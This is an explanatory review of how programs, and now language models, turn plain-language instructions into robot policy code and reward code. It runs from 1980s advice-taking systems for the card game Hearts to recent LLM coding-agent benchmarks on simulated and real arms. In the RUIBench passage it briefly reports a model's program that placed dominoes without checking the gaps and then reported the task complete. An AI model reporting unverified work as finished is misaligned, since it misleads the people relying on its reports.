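# Language Models That Turn Instructions into Robot Policies and Reward Code

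## What it takes to make an instruction executable

Robots run programs, so an instruction in ordinary language has to be translated into a program before a robot can follow it. Human programmers have traditionally done this, but language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, now do much of it. From a few words of English, they write programs that control robots, build libraries of the useful ones, and write scoring programs that other systems use to learn by practice. Around 1980, a few artificial intelligence researchers worked on the same problem under the name "operationalizing advice". Their programs show clearly what the translation involves, because every step is explicit.

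Suppose a robot with one arm and a camera is at a kitchen table, and somebody tells it, "Move the cup somewhere safer." Most adults would know what to do, or at least what to ask. The robot's controller accepts only narrow commands, such as a position for the gripper and whether to open or close it, and the camera supplies a grid of coloured dots. Nothing in either corresponds to "safer". If the cup is about to fall off the edge, the middle of the table will do. If the cup is full and there is a laptop in the middle of the table, that is the worst place for it. If it holds hot tea and a toddler is nearby, only a high shelf will do. If there are two cups, the speaker has not said which one to move. The speaker also didn't say that the cup should stay upright on the way, because nobody would think to mention it, or how to tell when the job is finished.

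People never communicate everything relevant, as Jones (1990) pointed out in *Brainstormer*, an account of a program that took its advice in the form of proverbs. Speakers say enough for the listener to work out the rest from context, and a machine that takes advice has to work it out too.

### Advice that a player cannot follow

An instruction is operational when it mentions only things the machine can observe and actions it can take. Operationalizing an instruction means turning it into a procedure the machine can run. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983) gives an example from the card game Hearts, in which an instruction is perfectly clear but still useless to the machine.

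In Hearts, each player in turn plays one card to form a trick. Under the rules published by the games shop F.G. Bradley's, players must follow the suit of the first card if they can, and the highest card of that suit wins the trick. Winning is usually bad, because each heart in the trick adds one penalty point to the winner's score and the queen of spades adds thirteen. Mostow used the advice "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". An opponent who has run out of the suit can throw a heart or the queen onto the trick, and the player who led may end up taking it. The advice is sound and every word of it has a definite meaning, but players cannot obey it because they cannot see their opponents' cards.

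A player can look for visible signs. Mostow's work supplied some, and *Learning to Use Operational Advice*, by Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues, later put them into plain words. If every card of a suit is either out of play or in the player's hand, the opponents have none. If an opponent failed to follow a suit in an earlier trick, that opponent has run out of it. Both signs are reliable under the rules of the game, but they come late. They miss an opponent who ran out of clubs two tricks ago and has not yet had to show it. The executable version is therefore a substitute for the advice that catches only some of the cases the adviser had in mind. Mostow's definition allowed for this, since it required only an executable procedure, "perhaps heuristic", meaning that it could be a rule of thumb.

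Hearts was also an easy domain because its advice is well-defined. Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, first defined operationalization as turning well-defined expressions that a machine cannot execute into ones that it can. "Somewhere safer" isn't well-defined, so a robot that receives it has to settle what the words mean before it can look for visible signs of safety.

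### From "avoid taking points" to "play low"

Mostow's first program for this, FOO, short for First Operational Operationaliser, worked by rewriting. Cardiff University's *Example Learning System*, a page of notes on machine learning, traces how FOO handled the most basic advice in the game, "avoid taking points". A person first had to write the advice as a clause in LISP, a programming language that was then the usual one for such work:

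`(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`

FOO then replaced terms with their definitions, a step called unfolding. Unfolding "avoid" and "trick" turned the clause into the goal that I take no points during a scenario in which each player plays a card and then the winner takes the trick. This goal was longer and no more useful than the clause, but FOO could examine its parts separately. Playing a card never gives anyone points, so FOO dropped that part. Taking the trick can, so FOO unfolded "take points" there and got the requirement that no point card should come to me while the winner is picking up the cards.

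FOO then used partial matching to compare two expressions, one in which the trick's winner takes some card and one in which I take a point card. They describe the same event if I am the winner and the two cards are the same. This reduces the advice to the recognisable rule "do not win a trick that has points in it."

It still isn't operational, because others have yet to play when I choose my card, so I usually don't know who will win. A few more rewriting steps got around this, and FOO arrived at roughly this rule: if I am following suit and the trick may contain points, play a low card. A player can check the suit, judge whether points are possible, and see which cards in hand are low.

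Jones described FOO as a kind of compiler for a very high-level language. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor.) The comparison fits because FOO did all its work in advance and produced a complete player from scratch. It is too generous in one respect, because a compiler must preserve the meaning of its input and FOO's rewriting did not. Even small differences in the resulting rule matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues word the low-card rule so that, if the trick already has points, the player plays a card lower than the highest so far. This defines "low" but doesn't cover tricks where the points come later. Suppose the first of three players leads the six of clubs and the second, seeing no points on the table, plays the king. The third has no clubs and drops the queen of spades, so the second player takes thirteen points. The version in the Cardiff notes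 covers this case because it applies when points are possible.

FOO's rules turned "avoid taking points" into a search procedure as well as the low-card rule. The procedure looks for cards that will definitely keep the player from taking points in the current trick. Somebody had to decide which version to build. Mostow's next program, BAR, addressed that choice with means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal and picks a step that narrows the difference. Earlier programs of this type relied on a hand-written table that linked each kind of difference to a suitable step. BAR worked out the links by analysing the rewriting rules themselves, so a programmer could add a rule without changing the rest. It also planned in a simplified version of the problem before filling in details. Mostow reported that BAR cut the number of alternatives by a factor of a thousand compared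 with an earlier operationalizer, presumably FOO, but a user still had to choose among the remaining plans.

### Four jobs left to people

The programs of this period automated the rewriting. Around it, people went on doing four jobs:

1. Writing the advice in a formal language. The 1979 plan was for a system that would take in natural language, but FOO's input was the LISP clause above.
2. Supplying domain knowledge. FOO could unfold "trick" only because somebody had written a definition of a trick. Mostow and Hayes-Roth listed a description of the task and definitions of its concepts among the things the system had to take in.
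3. Choosing among possible translations, a job that BAR made much smaller.
4. Judging the result: whether the procedure works, and whether it does what the adviser meant.

Supplying the knowledge was probably the largest task in making an instruction executable. *Knowledge Acquisition, Knowledge Programming, and Knowledge Refinement* (Hayes-Roth, 1980) describes a two-year Rand Corporation project in which a person first had to give the machine enough concepts, constraints and rules of thumb to reach some minimal level of performance before experience could refine that knowledge. One person can do this in reasonable time for a card game with fifty-two cards and a page of rules, but the list of what a machine would need to know in a kitchen has no obvious end.

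Evaluating the result got the least attention. Cardiff University's *Automated Advice Taking* divides the process into five stages (request, interpret, operationalise, integrate, evaluate), and most of the published effort went into operationalising. Well over a decade after FOO, Fürnkranz and colleagues knew of no program that had used FOO's advice to play Hearts. They saw why when they tried to build one. The translated pieces of advice contradicted each other, with nothing to indicate which should take priority, and some recommended every legal card in some positions.

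The team resolved conflicts between pieces of advice by having a program learn from play. The simplest player that used FOO's translated advice gave each piece one vote for every card it favoured and played the card with the most votes. In three tournaments of 100,000 games each, it averaged 4.2 to 4.4 points a game, while an opponent that chose legal cards at random averaged about 7. Lower scores are better in Hearts, so the translated advice helped. A third player in the same games had learned, over many practice games, how much weight to give each piece of advice in each kind of situation, and it averaged 3.5 to 3.9. The gain over plain voting is modest, and the team did not set out to build a strong player, but learning the weights settled the conflicts without asking a person. This was possible because Hearts has a score, and there is no such score for how safe a cup is.

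### Instructo-Soar takes English

Writing the advice in a formal language was the first of these jobs to become unnecessary. Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995) described Instructo-Soar, a program that learned from a teacher who typed ordinary English sentences. It controlled a simulated robot in a simulated room with tables, blocks of different colours and materials, two buttons, a light and an electromagnet. Its designers gave it primitives, which are ready-made actions that more complicated behaviour can call on. These were moving to a table, opening or closing the hand, and moving the arm up, down, or above something. The program acted when a sentence matched an action it knew, and otherwise asked how to do what the sentence described.

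The teacher explained "Pick up the red block" in six steps: go to the yellow table, move the arm above the block, raise the arm, lower it, close the hand and lift. The teacher had at first skipped raising the arm, which the robot must do before it can move the arm above anything. When the teacher announced that the operation was finished, the program guessed the goal of "pick up". It crudely assumed that everything that had changed since the command was part of the goal, so picking up a block meant holding it, with block and gripper in the air, while standing at a table. It showed this guess to the teacher, who could remove the condition about the table. On later runs, the program used what it knew about the effects of its actions to work out why each step had helped, and kept only the conditions that mattered.

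Only the program's primitives were fixed. Once it had learned "pick up", it could use that as a step in lining up blocks, and in one test it stored about 4,700 new rules while following a script of 100 instructions. It could also learn facts and prohibitions. After a teacher told it never to grasp red blocks and explained that red blocks are explosive, it would let go of an explosive block that it had closed its hand around.

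Huffman and Laird's program used less of the English than it appears to, though. When it was first given the sentence "Move the red block left of the yellow block", it created a new, empty action and ignored the words "left of", even though it could perceive that relation. The teacher had to demonstrate, through primitives, what the sentence already stated. Because the program stored each step of a procedure as a separate rule, it had nowhere to store a condition on a whole journey, such as going to the other room without walking on the carpet. It also couldn't ask which block the teacher meant by "the explosive block" if it didn't know. It perceived its room completely and without error, which Huffman and Laird called clearly unrealistic for a physical robot.

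If Instructo-Soar had received the instruction about the cup, it would have asked how to carry it out. The teacher would have named a table and talked it through the steps, and the program would have proposed that the goal was for the cup to be on that table. The teacher would therefore have decided what "safer" meant before typing anything. The teacher still did three of the four jobs: supplying the missing knowledge, checking the goals, and choosing, step by step, when the program had two ways to do something.

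### Terms for the modern systems

The systems that now do this work combine a few parts that neither FOO nor Instructo-Soar had.

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Its training text includes computer code as well as manuals, recipes and stories in which cups fall off tables, so it can answer an English request with a plausible program. It can also use its world knowledge, the general facts and common sense that nobody entered for the task at hand. Somebody had to define a trick for FOO, for example, whereas a language model's training text contains the rules of Hearts many times over.

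The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. It contains the instruction and, for a robot, usually a human-written list of the primitives the program may call, perhaps with a few worked examples.

A policy determines a machine's next action from its observations. FOO's low-card rule is a small policy that takes the state of the trick and outputs a card. When a language model writes a program that does this for a robot, the program is called policy code.

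A reward function gives a robot's behaviour a number, higher for better, and reward code is a reward function that a language model has written. For the cup, the function might give more reward the farther the cup is from the edge of the table. Unless the function also subtracts reward for spills, the robot could empty the cup over the laptop and score just as well.

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by that number. The learner acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward. The Hearts players that learned to weigh FOO's advice used this method, with each game's final score as the reward.

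This kind of learning takes many trials. The faster of the two kinds of Hearts learner needed about 10,000 games to reach its best performance, and a real robot arm could break many cups in that many attempts. Robots therefore mostly learn this way in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings. A simulator can reproduce Hearts exactly, but in a kitchen it only approximates friction, weight and the way tea moves in a cup, so a policy that does well in simulation can still fail at a real table.

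## Robot policies written as code

When a language model writes a robot's policy as code, the robot does not have to learn by trial and error.

One alternative is for designers to give the robot a fixed list of named actions, such as "find the sponge" or "go to the table", from which the model picks one at a time. SayCan, a robot planner from 2022, worked this way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of coding agents for robots, reports that the model scored a written description of each action, SayCan adjusted the score using a learned estimate of whether the action could succeed from the current state, and the robot carried out the action with the highest score. The model cannot choose an action that is missing from the list, such as "move the cup away from the edge".

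The other alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. It needs no menu, but it has to learn from large numbers of recorded demonstrations, and if it closes the gripper too early, nobody can trace the error to a line of code.

Policy code also relies on ready-made primitives, but a program can combine them with loops, conditions and arithmetic to produce behaviour that no single primitive provides. The program also remains available after the task is done, and Li and colleagues point out that a programmer can run it again from a different starting position, compare it with an earlier version, or repair the one routine that fails.

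### From a comment to a moving arm

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most later systems follow. It used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, without further training. The prompt contained hints, which were import statements that showed the model which functions it may call, and examples, which were instructions written as comments, each followed by code that carries it out correctly. The user's instruction was added at the end as another comment, and the model wrote the code that followed.

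Some of the functions handled perception. For instance, `get_pos("red block")` ran an object detector and returned the block's coordinates. Others handled control, such as `put_first_on_second`, which picked up one object and placed it on another or at a given point. When told to move the red block a bit to the right, the model wrote code that fetched the block's position, added 0.1 to one coordinate and called the pick-and-place function, so it didn't need a predefined skill for moving things "a bit to the right".

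Another instruction was to move the red block right, five centimetres at a time, while it was to the left of the blue bowl. The model wrote a loop that looks up both positions on every pass, so the robot reacts to what the camera detects even though the model finished writing the code before the arm moved.

The model could also call functions that did not exist. The system scanned the generated code for undefined functions, prompted the model to write each one, and repeated this on the new code until none were left. In one example, the model wrote a function to compute the area an object takes up in the image, and inferred from the name `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` that an existing primitive returned the corners of a box. This procedure resembles the unfolding step in FOO, except that a person had to write FOO's definitions beforehand. On 37 robotics programming problems, the largest Codex model passed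 the tests on 95% when it could split the code into functions this way and on 81% when it wrote everything in one block.

Liang and colleagues' best-known example concerns the word "faster". The robot had been moving right at a velocity of 0.1 until it saw an apple. The next instruction was to do it again "but faster, to the left, and with a banana", and the model wrote a loop that looks for a banana and sets the velocity to −0.2. The instruction implies the minus sign but not the doubling, since 0.15 or 0.3 would also have been faster. Liang and colleagues call this behavioural common sense, and the guess is reasonable, but nothing in the program shows that the speed was a guess.

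Liang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls, running each task 50 times, and compared it with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. CLIPort did better on familiar spatial tasks, with 97% success against 89% for the generated programs. When both the instructions and the objects were new, CLIPort failed almost every time, while the generated programs completed 80% of the long tasks and 62% of the spatial ones. A language model that planned in English completed 64% of the new long tasks, but Liang and colleagues judged such planners unusable for tasks that need exact positions.

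Liang and colleagues also described the programs' limits. The detectors of the time could not identify a path as "bumpy". The system could not follow an instruction such as "build a house with the blocks" because no example in the prompt showed how to build anything complicated. It treated every instruction as feasible and could not check in advance whether its code was correct.

### Eight choices in a program about a cup

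A model might write a program like this for "Move the cup somewhere safer." The primitives are made up but resemble those real systems supply. Distances are in metres, and the numbers mark choices the instruction did not specify.

```python
# Move the cup somewhere safer.
cup = find_objects("cup")[0]                        # 1
table = get_box("table")                            # 2
spots = [p for p in grid_points(table)
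         if distance_to_edge(p, table) > 0.15       # 3
         and distance_to_nearest_object(p) > 0.10]  # 4
spot = min(spots, key=lambda p: distance(p, cup))   # 5
pick_up(cup, keep_upright=True)                     # 6
put_down(cup, spot, speed=0.1)                      # 7, 8
```

1. If there are two cups, the program takes whichever one the detector lists first.
2. Every candidate spot is on the table, so the high shelf can never come up.
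3. "Safer" now means more than 15 centimetres from the edge. This is a visible sign standing in for the real thing, as in FOO's rule for playing low.
4. The spot must be 10 centimetres from the nearest object, whatever it is. A laptop counts the same as a spoon.
5. The cup goes to the nearest spot that qualifies. The spot farthest from every hazard would also fit the instruction.
6. A model that has read a lot about cups will probably keep this one upright, but a program that didn't would match the words just as well.
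7. Ten centimetres a second may be too fast for a full cup.
8. The task is over when `put_down` finishes, and nothing checks whether the cup is still standing.

The program also crashes if the table is too crowded for any spot to qualify, because `min` then has nothing to pick from. Nobody planned this behaviour, but since the crash happens before the arm moves, it might be the best outcome when the cup holds hot tea.

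Anyone who can read Python can find these choices and change them, for example from 0.15 to 0.3. A network that outputs motor commands involves similar choices, but they don't appear in readable code. The model could also have generated questions for the speaker about some of these choices before writing any code.

A program can check its own progress. *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) got models to write robot plans with such checks. Its prompt listed the available actions and objects and gave a few example plans. Before each step, a plan asserted what had to be true and included a recovery step in case it wasn't. A plan for microwaving salmon, for example, checked whether the robot was close to the salmon and, if not, sent it to find the salmon. It then checked whether the microwave was open and, if not, had the robot open it.

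In a simulated home, GPT-3 completed 34% of the tasks when the example plans contained checks and 28% when they didn't, a difference within the variation between runs. When Singh and colleagues removed the explanatory comments from the examples, it completed 30% with checks and 18% without. It completed no tasks when the prompt described the available objects and the example plans in English instead of code. The team left the checks out on a physical arm because of real-world uncertainty. The simulator records whether the microwave is open, but a robot has to infer this from a camera image.

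### What happens without the human-made parts

These experiments don't separate the model's contribution from that of the people who wrote the primitives. A single call to `put_first_on_second` locates an object, grasps it, lifts it, carries it and releases it. Human designers supply such functions, along with the examples and descriptions in the prompt. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this scaffolding matters by removing it in stages.

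The seven simulated tasks were lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, rearranging a stack, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. The 12 models tested ranged from OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to its GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and open models such as Kimi K2. Each task had 100 trials in each of eight settings, or tiers. In the four S tiers, the model wrote one program and had only one attempt. In the four M tiers, it received some information about what had happened and could write more code, but the scene was not reset between attempts.

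| Tier | Primitives | What the model had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | high-level | exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | high-level | positions estimated from camera images |
| S3 | low-level, with usage examples | camera data |
| S4 | low-level, no usage examples | camera data |
| M1 | high-level | as S2, plus the program's printed output and error messages |
| M2 | high-level | as M1, plus the camera image itself |
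| M3 | high-level | as M1, plus a written description of the image and what had changed |
| M4 | low-level, with usage examples | as M3 |

With the high-level primitives, a program can get the position of the red cube and a good way to grasp it, then send the hand there. With the low-level ones, it gets the pixels that belong to the red cube, a depth value for each pixel, and a list of possible grasps in the camera's coordinates. It then has to turn the pixels into points in space, convert from the camera's coordinates to the room's, choose a grasp, and use a solver to find the seven joint angles for every position along the way. A mistake in any of these steps can send the hand to the wrong place.

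Average success fell at each step from S1 to S4. Some of the low-level programs did not run, but Fu and colleagues found that this explains only part of the drop. Usage examples, which S3 includes and S4 omits, helped almost every model.

None of the models matched the human programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average in the single-program tiers. But the human programmers had a large advantage. They were seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience programming robots. They used the same primitives as the models, but the models had one attempt, while the humans could run a script, find the bug and try again until it was reliable. This took them up to a day for lifting or stacking cubes and two to three weeks for inserting the peg or passing an object between arms.

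Most models also did better when they could read their program's output and error messages and try again (M1), and some added print statements to get more information for the next attempt. Adding the raw camera image (M2) made results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely see code together with pictures of a robot at work in training. Results were best when a separate vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, described the scene and then what had changed after each attempt (M3). With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level primitives (M4) than it had with high-level primitives and a single program (S2).

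M2 and M3 differ in more than the use of pictures or words. In M3, the describing model was always Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the 12 models in these tests, and it also judged whether the task was complete. A weak coding model in M3 therefore had help from a strong one. This help also takes time. When Gemini 3 Pro stacked cubes, an average trial took 20 seconds in S2 and 114 seconds in M3.

In one demonstration on a real arm, a description helped the coding model deal with an obstruction. The instruction was to place the blue cube on top of the yellow cube, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a stack, under the yellow cube and a green cube that the instruction didn't mention. The describing model reported the obstruction and suggested taking the stack apart. The coding model then wrote a program that moved the green cube aside, moved the yellow cube, and put the blue cube on the yellow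 one.

That program contains the same sort of guesses as the cup program. It put the green and yellow cubes 20 centimetres from the stack, on opposite sides, without checking that either place was free. It also assumed that the cubes were about five centimetres high, with a comment that this is the usual height.

### CaP-Agent0 against people and trained networks

Fu and colleagues then combined the methods that had worked into CaP-Agent0, a system that uses only low-level primitives. It has the written descriptions from M4 and two additions.

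One addition is a small skill library. Fu and colleagues extracted every function from the successful S3 programs of all 12 models, and Gemini 3 Pro picked out nine that recurred and weren't tied to a particular task. Eight do geometry, such as converting a depth image into points in space or splitting a path into short steps. The ninth picks a grasp that approaches from above, so it is the only one that specifies how to handle objects. The programs came from the same seven tasks that Fu and colleagues later used for testing, which gave the library an advantage on those tasks.

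The other addition is parallel drafting. At each turn the system collects nine candidate programs, and a model merges them into one. In the strongest version, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each write three of the candidates. The merged programs tended to include fallbacks for failures that hadn't happened yet, whereas a single model usually added a fallback only after a failure.

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The three-model version completed 97 of 100 trials of lifting a cube, 98 of stacking, 100 of wiping a spill, 89 of rearranging the stack and 74 of lifting with two arms. It completed only 20 handovers and never inserted the peg. Its average was 68.3%, about 20 points below the human programs. Fu and colleagues also tried a prompt telling the model to act as an experienced debugger and trust nothing without evidence, but the average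 fell slightly, to 65.4%.

In two further tasks, a wheeled humanoid had to find and pick up an object in a simulated house, with 25 trials each. CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of trials, compared with 36% for the human-written program. It did better largely because it moved to get a better view when it had come too close and lost sight of the radio. Both picked up a soda can in 72% of trials.

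LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that modifies familiar tasks to test whether a robot has merely memorised them, was much harder. Fu and colleagues ran 30 of its tasks 50 times each to compare CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs. Some tasks changed the instruction, for example by asking the robot to put the frying pan, rather than the moka pot, on the stove. On these, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 18%, 17% and 14% of trials across three groups of tasks. The best VLA, π0.5, managed about 1% or less on each group, and the other two failed every time. When only the starting positions changed, π0.5 beat CaP-Agent0 on two of the three groups, by 38% to 26% and 20% to 12%, and CaP-Agent0 led on the third by 22% to 17%.

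A program that looks up whatever object the instruction names can handle a new name better than a network trained on the old one. But the program still failed more than 80% of the time when the instruction changed, and many of the failures came from the primitives it called. When the program searched for the can of alphabet soup, the image model often returned the can of tomato sauce. The arm moved without accounting for obstacles, so it knocked things over on the way to its target.

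### Training the model that writes the code

The models in these experiments had no special training for robots. Fu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. The model wrote a program, the simulator ran it, and the result determined the reward. Training used exact object positions so that a correct program would not lose reward because of a faulty detector, but the tests used positions estimated from camera images.

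After 50 rounds of training per task, success rose from 25% to 80% for lifting a cube, from 4% to 44% for stacking, and from 30% to 93% for wiping a spill. On a real arm, with 25 trials per task, success rose from 24% to 84% for lifting and from 12% to 76% for stacking, compared with 92% and 84% for the human-written programs.

Before training, the model's stacking program calculated where the red cube should go, then moved the hand there and opened it without first picking up the cube. It also used a fixed height of five centimetres. The trained model's program grasped the cube first and calculated the height from the measured sizes of both cubes. The model learned these lessons about cause and effect in a particular setting, and Fu and colleagues tested them only on those three tasks and a few close variants, such as putting a tennis ball on a cube.

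### Stronger models need less help

All 12 models that Fu and colleagues tested are now about a year old or older. Li and colleagues report that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, reached 99.0% on the same benchmark with OpenRUA, a 2026 system that gives a coding agent almost no primitives. The agent gets a terminal, the robot's standard software interface, a short description of the sensors and limits, documentation, and a few starter scripts. In most episodes it writes its own code for measuring, image processing and movement. The 99.0% isn't directly comparable with the 88.5% for human programs, because the agent keeps working during the task and the simulator pauses while it computes.

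OpenRUA's success depends heavily on the model it uses. On two groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, it succeeded 72.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 24.0% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. In Embodied Skill Bench, a second study that Li and colleagues describe, ready-made skills chosen for each task raised a weaker model's success rate on 100 LIBERO-PRO tasks from 11% to 63%. The strongest model's rate fell from 92% to 61% when it could use only skills. Scaffolding of this kind seems to make up for ability that a model lacks but hinder a model that already has it.

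*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence, because it kept the robot, cameras and tasks the same and changed only how the model gave its commands. The model could specify joint angles, small displacements of the hand, fixed steps, target positions or points in the camera image, or call whole skills such as picking and placing. In each case it either gave one action per reply or wrote a program that combined several. The 30 simulated tasks included the Tower of Hanoi and inserting a graphics card.

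Claude Opus 5.5's success rate ranged from 45% to 81% depending on how it gave commands, while the average difference between it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was only about two points. Writing programs instead of giving one action at a time raised Opus 5.5's success rate from 64% to 75% and roughly halved the cost. GPT-6 Astra gained less than three points, probably because it tended to wrap a single action in code. Whole skills, the most scaffolded option, were among the best choices for Opus 5.5 when it gave one action at a time but the worst, at 69%, when it could write programs. Each figure rests on 150 episodes, so gaps of a few points may be noise.

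The advantage of programs disappeared on a real arm. Over five tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 36% of the time with programs and 42% with single actions, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 56% of the time with programs and 60% with single actions. Depth readings were noisy, grasps slipped, and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position sometimes differed by 1.5 centimetres. One of Claude's programs placed three dominoes in a row without checking the gaps between them, then reported the task complete. Programs can contain checks, as Singh and colleagues' plans did, but the model has to foresee what will need checking.

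### When the model writes the controller too

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), the language model writes the whole controller instead of calling primitives such as "grasp the cube". The controller is the code that reads the camera at every moment and decides how the hand should move next. It runs for one full attempt without the model. The model then receives images and a log of the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong, and writes a new version. Kumar used Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent, running a Claude Sonnet 4 model. The work was entirely in simulation, with one camera and no access to true object positions.

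The system learned to lift a cube after three calls to the model. Its first controller hovered above the cube because its depth estimate was off by 2.5 centimetres, and its second pushed the cube down while closing the fingers. The third succeeded in its first trial and in four repeats. Picking up a can took two calls. The first controller looked for a silver can, but the can appeared red in the camera image. The next looked for red and was drawn towards a small red marker on the bin. Once the model limited the search to the largest red patch, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials.

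Stacking was harder and took 20 versions. For the first six, the model adjusted movements without success. It then concluded that errors of five to eight centimetres were too large to come from poor tuning and looked for a mistake in the vision code. It found two, including a wrong sign in the formula that converts pixels to positions. The success rate eventually reached 91%. In the remaining failures, the fingers bumped the lower cube while setting down the upper one. The model correctly identified this problem but did not solve it.

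A model that picks from a menu could not have fixed that sign, because it has no access to the code behind the menu. The method's success depends on the model, however. When Kumar ran the same three tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent and GPT-5.3, the agent didn't produce a working controller for any of them, even for lifting the cube.

### What the primitives have already decided

Even Kumar's controller relied on a ready-made function that converted small hand movements into joint commands. Every system in this section starts with functions like this, and the designers' choice of functions limits what the model's programs can do.

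A program that calls `find_objects("cup")` gets whatever the detector labels a cup. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such programs rely on their perception functions without verifying them. If the detector returns the tomato sauce, the program will deliver the tomato sauce. The survey also describes the accuracy of the primitives as a ceiling, because rearranging calls cannot make any one of them more reliable. Errors also accumulate, so if each of ten calls works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten will work only about 60% of the time.

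The people who supply the robot's functions also decide how it moves. They choose how high above the table the fingers open in `put_down` and whether the path planner steers the arm around the laptop. The model can set a value such as speed only if they made it a parameter.

The most important design choice may be which properties of the world the perception primitives return. If they return only an object's position and size, a program built on them cannot distinguish a full cup from an empty one, whatever the language model that wrote it knows about cups. Fu and colleagues gave one of their real robots a primitive that sends a picture and a question to a vision-language model. A program could use it to find out whether a cup is full, provided the language model writing the program includes that question.

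## Frozen programs and skill libraries

FOO finished its Hearts player before the first deal and took no part in the game after that. Similarly, the model writes the cup program in the previous section, and the robot then runs it without the model. This is fast and takes little compute, but the model has to decide everything beforehand, including how to handle events that haven't happened yet. This section covers how much the model can decide in advance and how much of that work it can reuse.

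Suppose the robot has carried the cup halfway when the cup slips, lands on its side and rolls.

A frozen program is policy code that the model finishes before the task starts and that runs without further decisions by the model. After the robot drops the cup, the program in the previous section would still move the empty gripper to the chosen spot, open it, and end without an error. A more careful program might check whether the gripper still holds something and, if not, look for the cup again. But a cup on its side needs a different grasp from a standing one, and the model would have had to plan for that when it wrote the program.

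A skill is a tested function or written procedure that later tasks can reuse, such as one for standing a fallen cup upright. A library of skills saves the model from working out the same motion twice. The library doesn't detect that a cup has fallen, so something else has to detect it and choose the right skill.

An agent in the loop is a language model that keeps making decisions during the task. After the slip, it gets a new image and can call the stored skill, write different code, or move the laptop away from the tea first. Each decision takes time and costs money.

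### The same tools, used two ways

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares deciding in advance with deciding along the way. In its system, URAI (Universal Robot-Agent Interface), a programming agent writes the primitives, called tools, and revises them between tasks with guidance from a person. An execution agent then chooses one tool at a time, picks the points in the camera image where it should act, and reads the result before choosing again. A single pick-and-place call runs from approach to retreat, with no decisions by the model during the motion.

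Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each tried five simulated tasks from five starting layouts per task: pouring liquid into a cup, pouring balls into a vase, folding a shirt, swapping two blocks, and stacking three blocks. In one condition, the models used URAI as designed. In another, the model could look at the scene, measure depths and rehearse tool calls without moving the robot, and then had to write a single program that used the same tools. The program could branch on the tools' outputs and on new depth measurements, but it ran without the model. In the third, the model had no tools and moved the robot's fingertips from one target to the next.

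| Model | How it controlled the robot | Success | Minutes per episode | Output tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | one fingertip target at a time | 32% | 17.4 | 32,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | program written in advance | 24% | 15.1 | 38,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | decision after each tool call | 60% | 13.4 | 20,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | one fingertip target at a time | 16% | 13.8 | 6,900 |
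| GPT-6 Astra | program written in advance | 24% | 7.0 | 4,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | decision after each tool call | 52% | 9.4 | 4,700 |

Each row covers 25 episodes. Across both models, the programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24%), and the agents that decided after each call succeeded in 28 of 50 (56%). Half of that gap came from the block-swapping task, in which the robot has to move the blocks by way of an empty mat and press a button after every move. The agents succeeded in 9 of 10 episodes of this task, and the programs in 1 of 10. On the other four tasks, the agents succeeded in 19 of 40 episodes and the programs in 11 of 40.

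The programs didn't reliably save time or tokens either. Astra's saved a couple of minutes per episode and almost no tokens, while Opus 5.5's took longer and used nearly twice as many tokens. This is partly because the model wrote a new program for every episode and used it once, whereas a frozen program is meant to save time and tokens by being run many times.

Ge and colleagues let the programs take new camera images but not call a model to interpret them. Liang and colleagues' programs, by contrast, could run an object detector on every pass of a loop. Some of the gap may therefore come from what Ge and colleagues' programs could perceive, rather than from when the decisions were made.

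Even the more successful agents relied heavily on frozen code, because their tools carried out all the robot's movements. The same models did much worse without those tools. In this experiment, the best approach was to fix the motions in advance, then choose each motion and its target after observing the result of the previous one.

### Frozen programs on a physical arm

In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) fixed almost nothing in advance and let an agent write whatever code it needed during the task. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, had a physical arm, two cameras and seven simple commands, such as one that moves the gripper to a given position. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations, which included throwing an object at a target and turning dice to show a chosen number.

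The team compared it with two systems that prepare a program and then freeze it. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write a robot program, run it, study a record of every primitive call, and repair the program until it works. In Graph-as-Policy (*GaP*; Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents connect ready-made functions into a graph, where each connection passes data or a condition from one function to the next. The agents rehearse the graph in simulation, revise it, and hand it to a small program that runs it on the robot without a language model.

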